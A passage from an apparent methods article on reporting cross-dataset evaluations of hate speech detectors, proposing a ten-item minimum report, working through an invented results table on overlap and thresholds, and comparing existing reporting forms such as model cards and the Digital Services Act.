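Four of the six studies fully explain their label mapping, and four give the share of hate in every test set. Four rely on an F1 score, but only one of those gives the formula. None of the six gives recall for both classes on the held-out datasets.

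A low standard deviation across runs doesn't always mean that a detector is reliable. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50 or 200 English posts from MLMA, macro-F1 sometimes had a standard deviation of exactly zero over three runs because the model labelled every post offensive each time. A confusion matrix would make this obvious.

Ren and colleagues also tested how much fine-tuning on 500 of these posts harmed performance on OLID, the original training dataset. Macro-F1 averaged 0.435 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.226. The runs scored 0.371, 0.686 and 0.248, so the mean describes none of them well. The paper lists all three scores, which is more useful than giving only the mean and standard deviation.

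### The minimum report

These ten items follow the order in which researchers run a study.

1. The kind of shift the detector is supposed to handle, such as a new platform, language, targeted group or style. Without this, a score on another dataset doesn't show what the detector has generalised to.
2. The label mapping, each dataset's definition of hate, and the number of posts dropped. The same flag can be correct under one mapping and wrong under another.
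3. The number of hateful and non-hateful posts in the training, validation and test parts of every split. A change in class balance can alter scores even if the posts are no harder to classify.
4. The number of exact and near copies shared between training and test data, and any older collections that both draw on. A detector can label a copied post from memory.
5. The rule for choosing the model and the decision threshold without held-out labels. Choosing by the held-out score makes luck look like skill.
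6. Scores for five baselines: an always-hate rule, a keyword list, a source-only model without the new method, a prompted language model, and the same model trained on the held-out dataset's own training part. These show whether the new method adds anything and how much room for improvement remains.
7. A confusion matrix for each held-out dataset. Readers can use its four counts to calculate precision, recall and either version of macro-F1.
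8. One threshold-free score, either ROC AUC or average precision. This helps to distinguish a better ranking from a better-placed threshold.
9. The score from every training run, and an interval for the difference between detectors on each dataset. Training runs and samples of test posts vary for different reasons, so neither can stand in for the other.
10. Every detector's score for every test post, with the post's label and an identifier. Other researchers can then try another mapping, threshold or metric without running the models again.

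Calabrese and colleagues observe that most tests of hate speech detectors use another dataset or a harder split without clearly measuring how it differs from the training data. Measuring the difference precisely may be too much to ask of every study, but researchers can at least state which shift they intended to test and list what else changed.

The fifth item applies to the whole pipeline, including the training labels. Zhang and colleagues labelled their machine-written posts by a vote of six automated judges. To decide how many votes a post needed to be labelled hateful, they compared four thresholds on 14,385 HateXplain posts and picked the one with the best F1. They later used HateXplain as one of four external test sets. The reuse probably had little effect on the results, since they used its labels only to choose the threshold, but it meant that HateXplain was no longer fully held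 out.

Confusion matrices are especially useful when the test labels don't match the training task. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* describes tests in which models trained on general harmful speech have to find implicit hate, while explicit hate counts as negative. Such a model will flag many explicitly hateful posts, which count as false positives, so recall is more informative than F1. Readers can calculate both from the confusion matrix.

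Original scores and predictions also help readers find mistakes. For the smallest LLaMA model, fine-tuned on Measuring Hate Speech, Girón and colleagues report a relative AUC of 112.15% on HateCheck, meaning 112.15% of its AUC on Measuring Hate Speech. That AUC was 0.894, so the AUC on HateCheck would have to be 1.003, which is above the maximum of 1.

The same table lists the model's HateCheck score as 0.883, which is 98.8% of 0.894. They seem to have divided every HateCheck score in that table by the model's HateXplain score instead. The mistake raises every model's average percentage, although the checklist still has a higher average than fine-tuning after correction. Their formula for the out-of-domain score averages these percentages, but the values in their tables average plain ROC AUC. Readers can find both discrepancies only because the tables include the original scores.

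### A filled-in results table

In this invented example, researchers compare two detectors on three held-out datasets. They trained detector A on a large merged collection and detector B on a single dataset, and set each detector's threshold on validation posts from the same source as its training data. "Found" is the number of hateful posts a detector flagged, and "false alarms" is the number of harmless posts it flagged.

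| | Forum: 400 hateful, 600 harmless | News comments: 100 hateful, 900 harmless | Microblog: 200 hateful, 800 harmless | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: found / false alarms | 335 / 65 | 50 / 50 | 95 / 105 | |
| A: macro-F1 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.67 | **0.75** |
| A: ROC AUC | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| B: found / false alarms | 300 / 100 | 85 / 225 | 120 / 80 | |
| B: macro-F1 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.75 | **0.72** |
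| B: ROC AUC | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Always-hate rule: macro-F1 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Keyword list: macro-F1 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Model trained on the test dataset's own posts: macro-F1 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Test posts also in A's training data | 50% | 0% | 0% | |
| Test posts also in B's training data | 0% | 0% | 0% | |

A has the higher mean macro-F1, 0.75 against 0.72. A paper that reported only the means would name A as the better generaliser.

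A does no better than the keyword list on the microblog, but on the forum it beats a model trained on the forum's own posts. The forum result may have a legitimate explanation, such as a much larger training set, but it can also be a sign of overlap, which is a reason to look more closely.

Half of the forum posts are in A's training data. The other half contains 200 hateful and 300 harmless posts. On these, A finds 140 hateful posts and raises 60 false alarms, for a macro-F1 of 0.75, while B finds 150 and raises 50, for a macro-F1 of 0.79. When the posts in A's training data are removed, A's mean over the three datasets drops to 0.71, just below B's 0.72.

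Detector A still appears much better on the news comments, with a macro-F1 of 0.72 against 0.63 for B, but B has the higher ROC AUC there. The two metrics rank the detectors differently because B's threshold was too low for this dataset. According to the counts, B flagged 310 comments when only 100 were hateful. If the researchers raise the threshold until B flags 100 comments, as A does, B finds 60 hateful comments to A's 50, and its macro-F1 rises to 0.78.

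The two detectors already flag the same number of posts on the other datasets, so the researchers can compare their recall directly. The intervals below treat the posts as independent and depend on how many hateful posts only one detector found.

| Test posts | Flags per detector | Found by A | Found by B | Found only by A | Found only by B | B's lead in recall, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
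| Forum, copies removed | 200 | 140 of 200 | 150 of 200 | 15 | 25 | 5 (−1 to 11) |
| News comments | 100 | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 10 | 20 | 10 (−1 to 21) |
| Microblog | 200 | 95 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 15 | 40 | 12.5 (5 to 20) |

For the microblog, the difference is 25 posts out of 200. Its standard error is √(15 + 40 − 25²/200) / 200, or 3.6 percentage points, which gives the interval from 5 to 20 points.

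B finds more hate on all three datasets, although only the microblog result is clear on its own. B therefore probably generalises better, at least at ranking posts. But its threshold does not transfer well. A news site that used B with the original threshold would get 225 false alarms per 1,000 comments, compared with 50 from A. The report should include both findings, because adjusting a threshold is much easier than improving a detector's ranking.

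### Existing reporting forms

Several existing reporting forms cover parts of this list. GenBench, a project on generalisation in language processing, has an evaluation card on which authors classify their experiment. Züfle and colleagues include one for their hard data splits. In 2019, Google researchers proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 to describe a dataset and the people behind it. The EU Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on their automated moderation.

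| Form | What it covers | What is missing for checking generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| GenBench evaluation card | The motivation for the test, the type of generalisation, and the kind, source and stage of the shift | Label mapping, class counts and results |
| Model card | Intended use, training and test data, metrics, thresholds, and results by group | A requirement to test on a held-out dataset or check for overlap |
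| Data statement | Why the builders chose these texts, the language variety, and who wrote and labelled them | Later label mappings and detector results |
| Digital Services Act report | The purpose of automated moderation, indicators of its accuracy, its possible error rate, and safeguards | A fixed definition of the error rate, and the posts behind it |

The GenBench card corresponds to the first item of the minimum report. A data statement would help with the second item, because it states whose judgements the labels represent. Model cards are the broadest of the three and could include the confusion matrices and baselines, but authors decide how much detail to give.

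Of the four, only the Digital Services Act creates a legal duty. It requires very large platforms to break down accuracy by official EU language, which could reveal a detector that works well only in English. But the Act does not prescribe one way to calculate the error rate. A platform could report the share of automated removals that it reversed after an appeal. That figure would leave out false alarms that users did not contest and all the hate that the detector missed. Estimating missed hate requires a labelled sample of posts that the detector did not flag.

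### Objections

Most of the ten items add little work because they need only records or predictions that researchers already have. The always-hate score takes one line of arithmetic, and running a prompted language model on a typical test set takes little computing time. Dang and colleagues' four models each took four to seven hours to label about 240,000 texts on a single graphics card. At that speed, 10,000 test posts would take 10 to 18 minutes.

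Repeated training takes more computation, but many research groups can still do it. Bokaei and colleagues trained 14 detectors with five seeds each, a total of 70 runs, on one graphics card. Researchers who fine-tune much larger models may not be able to repeat training for every comparison. They could repeat it only for the main comparison and state which results come from a single run.

Page limits are a weaker objection, since most of the numbers can go in a supplementary file. Bokaei and colleagues' matrix has 196 scores. The paper already gives the class counts of each test set, so a reader could reconstruct the confusion matrix behind each score from two more numbers, the count of hateful posts found and the count of false alarms. That makes 392 numbers for one run of each detector. The main text could have one table for the most important comparison.

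A more serious problem is that platform rules may forbid researchers to republish posts, and people who deleted a post may not want it to circulate. But a predictions file doesn't need to contain any text. For a public dataset, researchers can identify posts by their existing row numbers, so anyone with lawful access can match predictions to posts. Shubeli and colleagues released their exact data splits and code, which makes this matching easier.

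If even the identifiers are sensitive, researchers can release only the labels and scores, with each detector's scores in the same order. Outsiders could then recalculate every metric and compare detectors on the same posts, but they could not check for copied posts, relabel anything or study particular kinds of error. The original researchers would have to check for copied posts themselves and report the counts. With very small datasets, a trusted archive may be safer than a public file.

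Competition organisers have a better reason to want a single number, because they need to rank the entries. But the choice of metric can change the winner. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a slightly higher average macro-F1 than the open model Qwen3-32B (80.1% against 79.9%), while Qwen has a higher average F1 for the hate class (78.9% against 73.1%).

Rankings may also affect which work gets attention. Opitz counted citations for the top eight systems in a 2017 competition on tweet sentiment. The two joint winners had 555 and 271 citations, and none of the other six had more than 30, although the scores were close. The winning papers may have been more useful for other reasons, so Opitz treats the effect of rank as speculation.

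Opitz suggests that competition organisers present several well-motivated metrics and accept more than one winner. If they need a single winner, they can average those metrics. For a competition on generalisation, organisers could announce the ranking formula in advance, keep the test labels hidden, and publish the confusion matrices and predictions afterwards. Others could then check whether the ranking depends on the metric, the threshold or one unusual dataset.
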